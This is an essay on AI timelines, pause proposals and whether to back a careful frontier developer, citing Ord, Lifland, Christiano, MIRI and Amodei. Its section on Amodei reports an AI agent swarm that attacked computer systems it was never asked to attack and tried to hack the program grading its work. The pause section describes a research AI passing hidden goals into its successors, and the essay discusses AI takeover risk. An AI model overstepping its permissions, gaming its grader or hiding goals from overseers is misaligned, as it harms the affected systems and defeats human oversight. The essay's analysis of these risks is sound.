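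If he was right, a careful developer makes the world safer by hurrying, so the insurance adds no net risk. But earlier AGI may instead come with a faster takeoff, as it does in the AI Futures Project's simulations. The overhang argument also fits badly with OpenAI's spending, because a developer gains less by arriving early when there are more chips. In *Our principles*, Altman defends buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small, and building data centres all around the world.

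Critics said at the time that ChatGPT had brought AGI closer and made coordination harder, because it intensified the race. Altman did expect, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that developers would probably have to slow down together at critical moments. Scott Alexander was unimpressed by promises of future action. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* on Astral Codex Ten, he compared the company to an oil firm that doesn't regret drilling and has no plans to stop, but intends to do an amazing job on climate change someday.

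### What the insurance costs

The argument that even a small chance matters when the stakes are enormous supports many causes, including asteroid defence and pandemic preparation. It also supports a pause in AI development, which would guard against many of the same disasters as a careful leader. So the argument doesn't justify backing a particular company unless we also know how much effort that would take and what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

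The biggest drawback of adding a developer at the frontier may be that it can bring AGI closer, by attracting investment and giving rivals someone to beat. Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023, but the independent researcher Andy Matuschak objected, in a note headed *Anthropic*, that the company had not discussed the incentives its founders, funders and staff would have to accelerate, or how its actions would affect other labs. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it later did.

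OpenAI's history also poses a problem for this view. In its Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. Anthropic, whose founding team had led the training of GPT-3, then used much the same argument to justify a second frontier company. If OpenAI is a careful developer, a second one adds less protection and more competition. If it isn't, this argument has already helped put a careless developer at the frontier.

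Supporters can reply that 10% is not a small chance, and Anthropic gave it as a minimum. Few people would ignore a one-in-ten risk of losing their house within a decade. Supporters also doubt that the alternatives would achieve as much, because an organisation that stays out of frontier development may lack money, expertise and influence when it needs them most. A developer at the frontier can also choose to slow down later, offsetting some of the speed it has added.

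Anthropic has begun to do this on a small scale. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, asked whether he was changing his doctrine. The call need not have been a change, since a company can want to lead and still want everyone to slow down. In November, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, and Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

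Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly little. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85. He supposes that once AI starts to improve itself, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, or 18 with the six-week delay. Nobody knows how far Anthropic's presence has brought AGI forward, but if it were a year, these delays would offset about a third of that.

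Supporters could answer that months of safety work on the most capable models are worth more than the months lost earlier. That helps only if the developer takes the time to do the work. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous work when it believes it lacks a significant lead. Its supporters therefore have a reason to want it well ahead.

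## The view that the uncertainty is too wide to pick a leader

Backing a careful developer helps only if that developer is still near the front when AI begins to do most AI research. People who hold this view doubt that anyone can know whether it will be, because that moment could come next year or decades from now. Toby Ord has made the fullest argument for taking this uncertainty seriously. Other writers have similar doubts because they think technologies spread slowly, or because a race argument depends on many assumptions being right.

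### Ord's argument

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord notes that well-informed people disagree. Amodei expected extremely capable AI in 2026 or 2027, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for AI that could do all remote work. Anyone who picks a narrow range of years must believe that the people who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly. Ord thinks this is overconfident, because among equals the other person sees more clearly half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

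Many of these experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. When Ord wrote, even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had an 80% interval for TED-AI that ran from 2027 to after 2050. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Forecasts of superintelligence are wider still. A commenter on the Forethought essay put the gap between Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates at 168 years, and Eli Lifland's at 137.

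Ord concludes that everyone should have a wide distribution over AI timelines. He suggests that averaging the experts' forecasts is a reasonable approach. If one expert gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2030 and another gives 10%, the average is 35%. The averaged forecast is usually wider than the individual ones because it includes one expert's early dates and the other's late dates.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, which leaves about a 10% chance that it arrives by 2029 and another 10% that it arrives after 2126. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. He thinks a policymaker who had such a forecast properly explained would say that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen, and that this answer would be a pretty good summary.

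The argument is strongest for outsiders, who can't check the experts' reasoning and have little basis for trusting one over another. Someone with better evidence than the other experts doesn't have to treat them as equals. Some people at AI companies may have such evidence, since much of the best evidence about the pace of AI research is now inside those companies.

### Forecasts since Ord's essay

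Ord's median was still 2038 when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in July 2026. He said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, but thought it unlikely. He was unsure, among other things, whether AI can improve itself through many small changes or whether progress needs rare creative ideas, which he thought models had not yet shown they could produce. He does not seem to have published a new median since then.

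Other forecasters have changed their timelines. In November, the independent evaluator METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Davidson also updated strongly towards shorter timelines in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, whose 2023 forecast Ord had used as an example, works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. She wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

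In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam found that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time was 33 times longer in the forecasts than in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times longer than in Google's. Mowshowitz thinks the updates are in the right direction, but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

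The evidence is also hard to interpret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain. So even people who saw the redacted evidence have reason to keep their forecasts fairly wide.

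But a distribution can be wide without being late. If one forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and another, like Ord in March, would give it perhaps 5%, the equally weighted average is more than one in four. This figure is rough because Ord's definition of transformative AI is more demanding than TED-AI. By Ord's own method, the November forecasts should therefore move his distribution earlier, although it would stay wide.

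### How a late arrival changes the cast

Ord expects much the same companies, technologies and political leaders as today if transformative AI comes in 2028. But if it comes in 2035, almost any current reason to back one developer over the others could have changed.

The leading companies may change. Ord suggests that a financial bubble could burst and take down the overextended firms that moved first. This would hurt the leaders most if they had borrowed or promised the most to get ahead. A rival with less debt could then buy their chips and hire their staff.

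The technology may be different too. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models, and researchers had not yet introduced the transformer, the design those models use. A new method could erase a lead built on experience with the old one. It could also make a careful developer's safety techniques obsolete, if they work only on today's kind of model.

Governments will also change, and by 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next. Ord told Wiblin that it is hard to know whether America will still be a reliable ally of Europe by then, which matters to anyone who wants to build AI for America. He sees no point in starting a European competitor if AGI is two years away, but thinks it could be the most important thing to do if AGI is ten years away.

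Ord argues that by 2035, American export controls would have given China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. By then, China may also have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Amodei supports the controls to preserve America's lead, but they could help China take it if advanced AI arrives that late, and nobody knows when it will arrive. Ord says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines.

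Ord shows that a late arrival could bring in a new leader, but he gives no probabilities for the changes he describes. Large companies sometimes survive a change of technology by buying the start-ups behind it. Still, each of the changes Ord describes becomes more likely with time.

### Slow diffusion and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on how long people take to use AI than on when it reaches a given level of ability. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. Companies first have to turn a capable model into useful products. Customers then have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work, which is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous or the law requires approval.

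If this is right, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters little. A country or company with the second-best model could benefit more than the leader by putting AI to better use.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe what they consider the median outcome, without assigning probabilities. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. Against catastrophic risks, they want governments to rely mainly on resilience, which is the ability to limit damage from any source and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures designed for a hard-to-control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

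They would also reject the house insurance argument for backing a careful leader. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their work, they argue that an insurer can set a price because it has data on past losses, while estimates of AI risk have no such basis. This is a fair objection to precise figures, but people also take precautions against events that have never happened. A government that refuses to state a probability and does nothing about an early arrival is still acting as if it were unlikely.

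The same summary divides their proposals into four groups: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical and political capacity that defences need, those that help whatever path AI takes, and those that assume AI remains under human control. The last group would be of little use if AI didn't remain under human control, so only part of the programme is independent of forecasts.

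*AI as Normal Technology* favors resilience, which counts against efforts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. According to one summary, the paper argues that such efforts concentrate power and create single points of failure. If everyone relies on one careful company, a theft or a bad decision there can affect the whole world.

In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the word "normal" misled some readers, and that they did not mean to suggest adapting to AI would be easy. They say policymakers will have to react quickly to unforeseeable effects instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". They also call for resilience to more diffuse harms as well as to catastrophes.

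Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect gradual change in the wider economy, but a weaker reason to expect it in AI research. An AI company can use a new model the day it finishes training, with no customers to persuade and few outside rules to satisfy. If METR's estimate is about right, AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably, even though most of the economy has changed much less. A fast takeoff could therefore begin inside one company while hospitals and law firms are still learning to use older models.

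Ord also argues that a new superintelligent system would lack experience. He compares it to a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. He thinks the system could take between six months and 20 years to reach senior level, depending on the job. But a system doesn't need to know how to run Apple to design a better AI, so this delay, too, is more relevant to the economy than to the race between developers.

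### Krishnan's 1,024 worlds

Scott Alexander argued that safety rules would not cause America to lose the AI race to China, because America had about ten times as much computing power and the rules would add only 1–2% to the cost of training a model. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (January 2026), Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but not with his conclusion.

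They disagree partly about how much safety rules would slow AI development. Krishnan notes that about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees are legal staff. That is 2.5% of the workforce, but he thinks they slow the company down by much more than 2.5%. Safety rules could slow an AI developer in the same way.

His broader objection is that the answer depends on at least five uncertain things:

- how fast takeoff is
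- how hard alignment is
- whether one company or several have the most capable AI
- how much regulation slows developers down
- how long China needs to catch up

Five factors with four possible values each give 1,024 possible worlds. Krishnan thinks Alexander's argument works in only a small fraction of them. If AI improves itself and China is close behind, every month counts, and a burdensome rule could be a disaster. If America has a lasting advantage in computing power, a six-month delay might do no harm. If progress is gradual, the winner may be the country that builds the best products, so it may not matter much who has the best model.

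Krishnan was writing about regulation, but an argument for backing a particular developer depends on most of the same things. Supporters of a fast takeoff tend to choose one combination of these and argue from there, and Krishnan's method shows how much they have assumed.

Counting worlds can also exaggerate the uncertainty, because the worlds are not equally likely. An argument that needs each of the five variables to fall in the favourable half of its range works in only 32 of the 1,024 worlds, or about 3%. But if each variable independently has an 80% chance of falling in that half, the argument has a 33% chance of working. Krishnan had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, choose the probabilities for a simulation, and he doesn't suggest that the result is accurate.

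An unlikely scenario can also dominate the decision. Krishnan says the real question is what winning or losing would be worth. If AI remains an ordinary technology, losing would put America in Europe's position, which he thinks is "not that bad". If AI becomes godlike, losing is permanent. He doesn't put much weight on AI improving itself without human help, but someone who gave it a 10% chance might still base the decision mainly on that 10%.

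### Who can ignore the rankings

Ord argues that wide uncertainty is no reason to ignore the possibility that transformative AI arrives early. He imagines a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as usual just because experts also consider it credible that nothing will happen. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, which accompanies the July interview, lists this reasoning among the common mistakes. Ord also puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. If it comes that soon, today's leading developers will probably build it.

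An anonymous commenter replying to the Forethought essay gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They think most people should prepare for AGI to arrive early, partly because work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if it comes early.

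This is a good argument for much safety work, but it doesn't apply as well to backing one company. A method for detecting deception in AI models could help whichever developer is in front in 2035, provided models still work in a similar way. Years spent helping one company get ahead could be worth little if that company had since gone bankrupt. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Backing a leader can be fast enough for 2027 but leave no fallback if those events come later.

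Ord advises people to spend less time following the daily news about AI and who is ahead. This is sensible for most people even if AGI is two years away, because they can't act on the latest ranking. He doesn't say that it makes no difference which company leads, and his premises don't support that stronger conclusion for everyone.

This view is strongest for people whose work takes years to produce results. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact. On his figures, there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Suppose that backing today's leader helps only if transformative AI arrives within those five years. To be equally worthwhile, it would have to do four times as much good as the book when it works. For someone who gives early arrival a 60% chance, it would need to do only two-thirds as much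 good as the book. People who disagree only about the date could therefore reasonably choose different work.

The conclusion doesn't follow for people whose decisions take effect soon. A safety researcher choosing an employer this winter, or an official deciding whose models to test first, should want to know who is ahead. Many of these choices are also easy to change. The researcher can move to another company in 2030 if the first one falls behind, and the official can test different models next year. A merger of all Western AGI projects would be much harder to undo, so people would need more confidence before choosing it that the chosen project will still be the right one in a decade.

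Ord accepts that people should specialise, and told Wiblin that some should work on early arrival and others on late arrival, as parts of one portfolio. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and let everyone else bet on it too. He also worries that people in AI safety will sacrifice their principles to please whichever companies are currently in the lead. They might regret this even if AGI came early, and if it came late they could have lost their credibility for the sake of a company that no longer mattered. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, which would apply to both the leader and its rivals.

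## The view that no developer should lead at the present pace

Ord supports a moratorium even though he can't say when transformative AI will arrive. Others want a slowdown because they think that superintelligence may be only a year or two away and that no developer will know how to control it by then. If they are right, who leads is secondary, since a careful company would lose control of its AI much as a careless one would.

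Some people who hold this view want frontier research to stop, while others only want it to slow down. The probabilities they give are also for different events.

### Pause first, then negotiate

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to align a SAR, which they now expected in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company would use a SAR to design its successors. If the SAR had goals of its own, it could build them into more capable systems, and humans might no longer understand the research well enough to notice. The forecasters called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

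Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says a pause would buy time and show China that America was serious about a deal. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so America probably can't do it alone. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

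The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 depends on a verified deal in which America and China ban runaway intelligence explosions. As 80,000 Hours describes it, researchers would use the time for a decade of cautious alignment work. Life would still change very fast, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that might have to last for decades. The paper includes a draft text and intermediate stages, because governments will not adopt the full treaty immediately.

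### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He gave more detail a week later in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

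He put the risk of a takeover within the next year at about 10%. That figure seems to allow for some slowing down, because he said the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. This doesn't conflict with the 10%, because the 50% assumes full speed and has no deadline.

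Christiano's immediate demand is narrower than Lifland's. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Securing the algorithms would take months, possibly six to 12.

The argument for improving security first is that a company may later need to stop in the middle of takeoff. If a rival can steal its models or methods at that point, the company can't risk stopping, even if it sees its AI going wrong. Better security would not make the AI safe. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during takeoff.

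### Does it matter who builds it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with methods remotely like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They say they are not exaggerating.

They argue that developers don't understand their models' inner workings well enough to choose the models' preferences, so a developer's good intentions don't carry over to the AI. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, puts it this way: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." It compares AI developers unfavourably with the operators of Chernobyl, whose field had proper safety manuals.

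This argument depends very little on predicting timelines. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a MIRI introduction to the subject, would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A range that wide is little help in choosing a leader, but MIRI sees nothing to gain from choosing one, whether the AI comes in 2027 or 2040.

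The argument needs near-certainty that alignment will fail. Suppose a careless developer has a 99% chance of causing extinction and a careful one 97%. Putting the careful one in the lead lowers the risk by only two percentage points, and almost any plan that avoids building superintelligence is better. If the chances are 50% and 30%, it lowers the risk by 20 points. Someone who accepts the 50% figure attributed to Christiano could therefore want a pause and still care a great deal about who leads if the pause fails.

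Yudkowsky and Soares also limit their claim to something like current methods. A careful company might find better methods, but it would need time to do so, which is an argument for slowing down rather than for trying to be first.

### A call from the front

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was by then widely seen as the leader, called on AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported.

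Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

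He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Today's models are strong enough for that, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with giving outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, a step Anthropic committed to alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

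But Amodei doesn't want anyone to halt training. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe it could build AI safely. He proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Until such a law passes, Anthropic is trying out its 14-day wait. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how far each wait would push back the milestones. His estimates are medians of wide distributions.

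| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, for every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining gains only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Häggström's total of 18 weeks counted every day of waiting as a day gained, but in practice researchers carry on with other work and older models. Even the 90-day version is far too short if Lifland is right that safety needs many years, and it is only a useful start if Amodei is right that one or two years could make a large difference.

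Amodei may also have commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A speed limit that applies equally to all companies tends to keep them in the same order, and Amodei says that pacing need not take away developers' commercial advantage. Karpf welcomes limits on the race but doesn't think the industry should police itself. His objection is a good reason to have someone outside the industry enforce the limits, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

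### Who gets ahead during a pause?

The main objection to a pause is that only careful developers would observe it. While they waited, a less careful company or China could take the lead, and the world would get superintelligence a little later from a worse developer.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against the idea that worried companies must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whatever their rivals do. He would prefer a decades-long global pause, but if the world can't get one, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible. Only companies still in the race could carry out his plan, which is to stop together at the brink of superintelligence and "burn the lead" by spending their last months of advantage on alignment research with very advanced AI. They would then release their own superintelligence just before the others caught up.

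In his reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argues that Alexander's fallback amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for American dominance, because both tell people who believe they are the good guys to accelerate. He argues that their rivals can believe the same of themselves with equally good reason, so if everyone follows this advice, everyone races. Buterin is right about the incentive, but a company that stops for this reason still has no way to deal with rivals that keep going.

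A more practical problem is that there may be very little lead to use for alignment work. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. That is not much time to align a system that many researchers expect to need years of work, even with the help of very capable AI. Alexander accepts that his fallback is dangerous but defends it as the best option left if a global pause fails.

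Supporters of a pause answer the objection about China by arguing that racing could give China better AI too. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Racing would then also leave America less able to stop, because China could continue from the same point.

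This answer is only partly convincing. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and America has more of them than China. The risk of theft also means that racing may fail to protect America's lead, but it doesn't show that pausing would protect it, because China's own developers could keep working.

How much progress a pause would lose depends on which work stops. If algorithms account for half of progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, and American companies keep adding computing power during Christiano's pause of six to 12 months, they would lose three to six months of progress. That is most or all of their estimated lead of four to seven months. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, because Chinese developers learn from American advances and would have fewer to copy. If the American companies also used the time to fix their security, they would lose fewer of their later discoveries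 to theft.

### Binding China as well

A pause would avoid the problem if China also observed it and each side could check on the other. Amodei wants to pursue such coordination while keeping America's lead and its export controls. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks America should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. If he is right, America may have to give up some of its lead to get a slowdown.

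There are a few signs of movement toward international agreement. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail. The same week, the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that threatens human survival, but it didn't call for slower development. These signs are a long way from a treaty, but they make Aschenbrenner's view that a treaty is fanciful somewhat harder to maintain.

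People can support an agreement even if their forecasts differ. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought America should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

Others would use the lead to get the agreement. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending America's lead to give the country more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. It also recommends faster work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. But China may see efforts to extend the lead as evidence that America doesn't want a deal.

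### The leader still has to agree

A leader that pauses alone slows the frontier only until the next company catches up. So a voluntary pause needs the leader and its closest rivals to act together, and any one of them can wreck it. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he admits that his view is not widely held.

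Someone who wants a pause still has reason to care which company leads, but more for its willingness to delay building superintelligence than for how safely it would build it. Amodei says a leading company has more power to move others towards good practice, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Helping a cooperative company take the lead could therefore use up some of the time that a pause would later have to recover.

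Governments could make the leader's consent less important by requiring all developers to slow down. According to the Institute for Progress, the employees' letter of July 2026 asked the US government to build the capacity to do this through international coordination, rather than to order an immediate halt. Until governments have that capacity, they will depend heavily on what the leading companies are willing to do and reveal.

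Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. A treaty alone fails his test that a plan should work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later, because governments might take years to negotiate it. Lifland's sequence does better, since it begins with a pause and has a fallback if talks collapse. An emergency pause is also risky if AI turns out to be further off. One objection in Patel's debate was that if developers pause now, people still won't understand what is at stake, so they might not support a second pause when it is needed more. Secure labs and reliable ways to verify an agreement would still be useful in 2035.

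## How well timeline forecasts have done

Claim (a), that the critical period is near enough to involve today's developers, is only as reliable as the timeline forecasts behind it. Over the last two years, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. But those forecasts were about test scores, revenue and specific achievements, and very few of the dates predicted for AGI have passed.

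### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2022 survey, their median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2060. In the 2023 survey, it was 2047.

These medians depend partly on how an analyst processes the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035. The analyst then has to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The medians also depend on how the question is worded. AI Futures Project notes that researchers gave very different answers when given a year and asked for a probability than when given a probability and asked for a year.

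Nobody can check these dates yet, but one question from the December 2024 survey already has an answer. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the more than 1,000 researchers surveyed gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

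Other groups did better on this question, but not well. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts thought the chance of this happening by 2030 was at least 50%, and another quarter thought it was 10% or less. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

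An event with a 7% chance happens about one time in 14, so a single surprise doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. But forecasters had already made a similar mistake about easier maths. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters and AI experts together to debate long-run dangers. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

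### Benchmarks and revenue

One-year forecasts have done much better. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI a year later. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
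|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
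| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was because later respondents could base their answers on a record set while the survey was open. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to 24%, already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

The survey underestimated revenue more than any other measure of progress. Its starting figure was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Someone who started from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, and expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only $19 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold in the year.

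Todd's own forecasts show the same tendency over a longer period. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel on both tests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July.

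Some forecasters expected change too soon. Todd found that what the heads of AI companies said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. So forecasters who misjudged what AI could do were often right about how much it would change the economy, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the economy adopts new technology slowly.

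### The time-horizon trend

Many AGI timelines now use a measure that METR introduced in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people on most of them. One of the shortest, which takes three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest takes eight hours and involves making a program that tests trading strategies run up to 30 times faster. The researchers had each AI model try every task about eight times, then fitted a curve to the results:

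P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster, and its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

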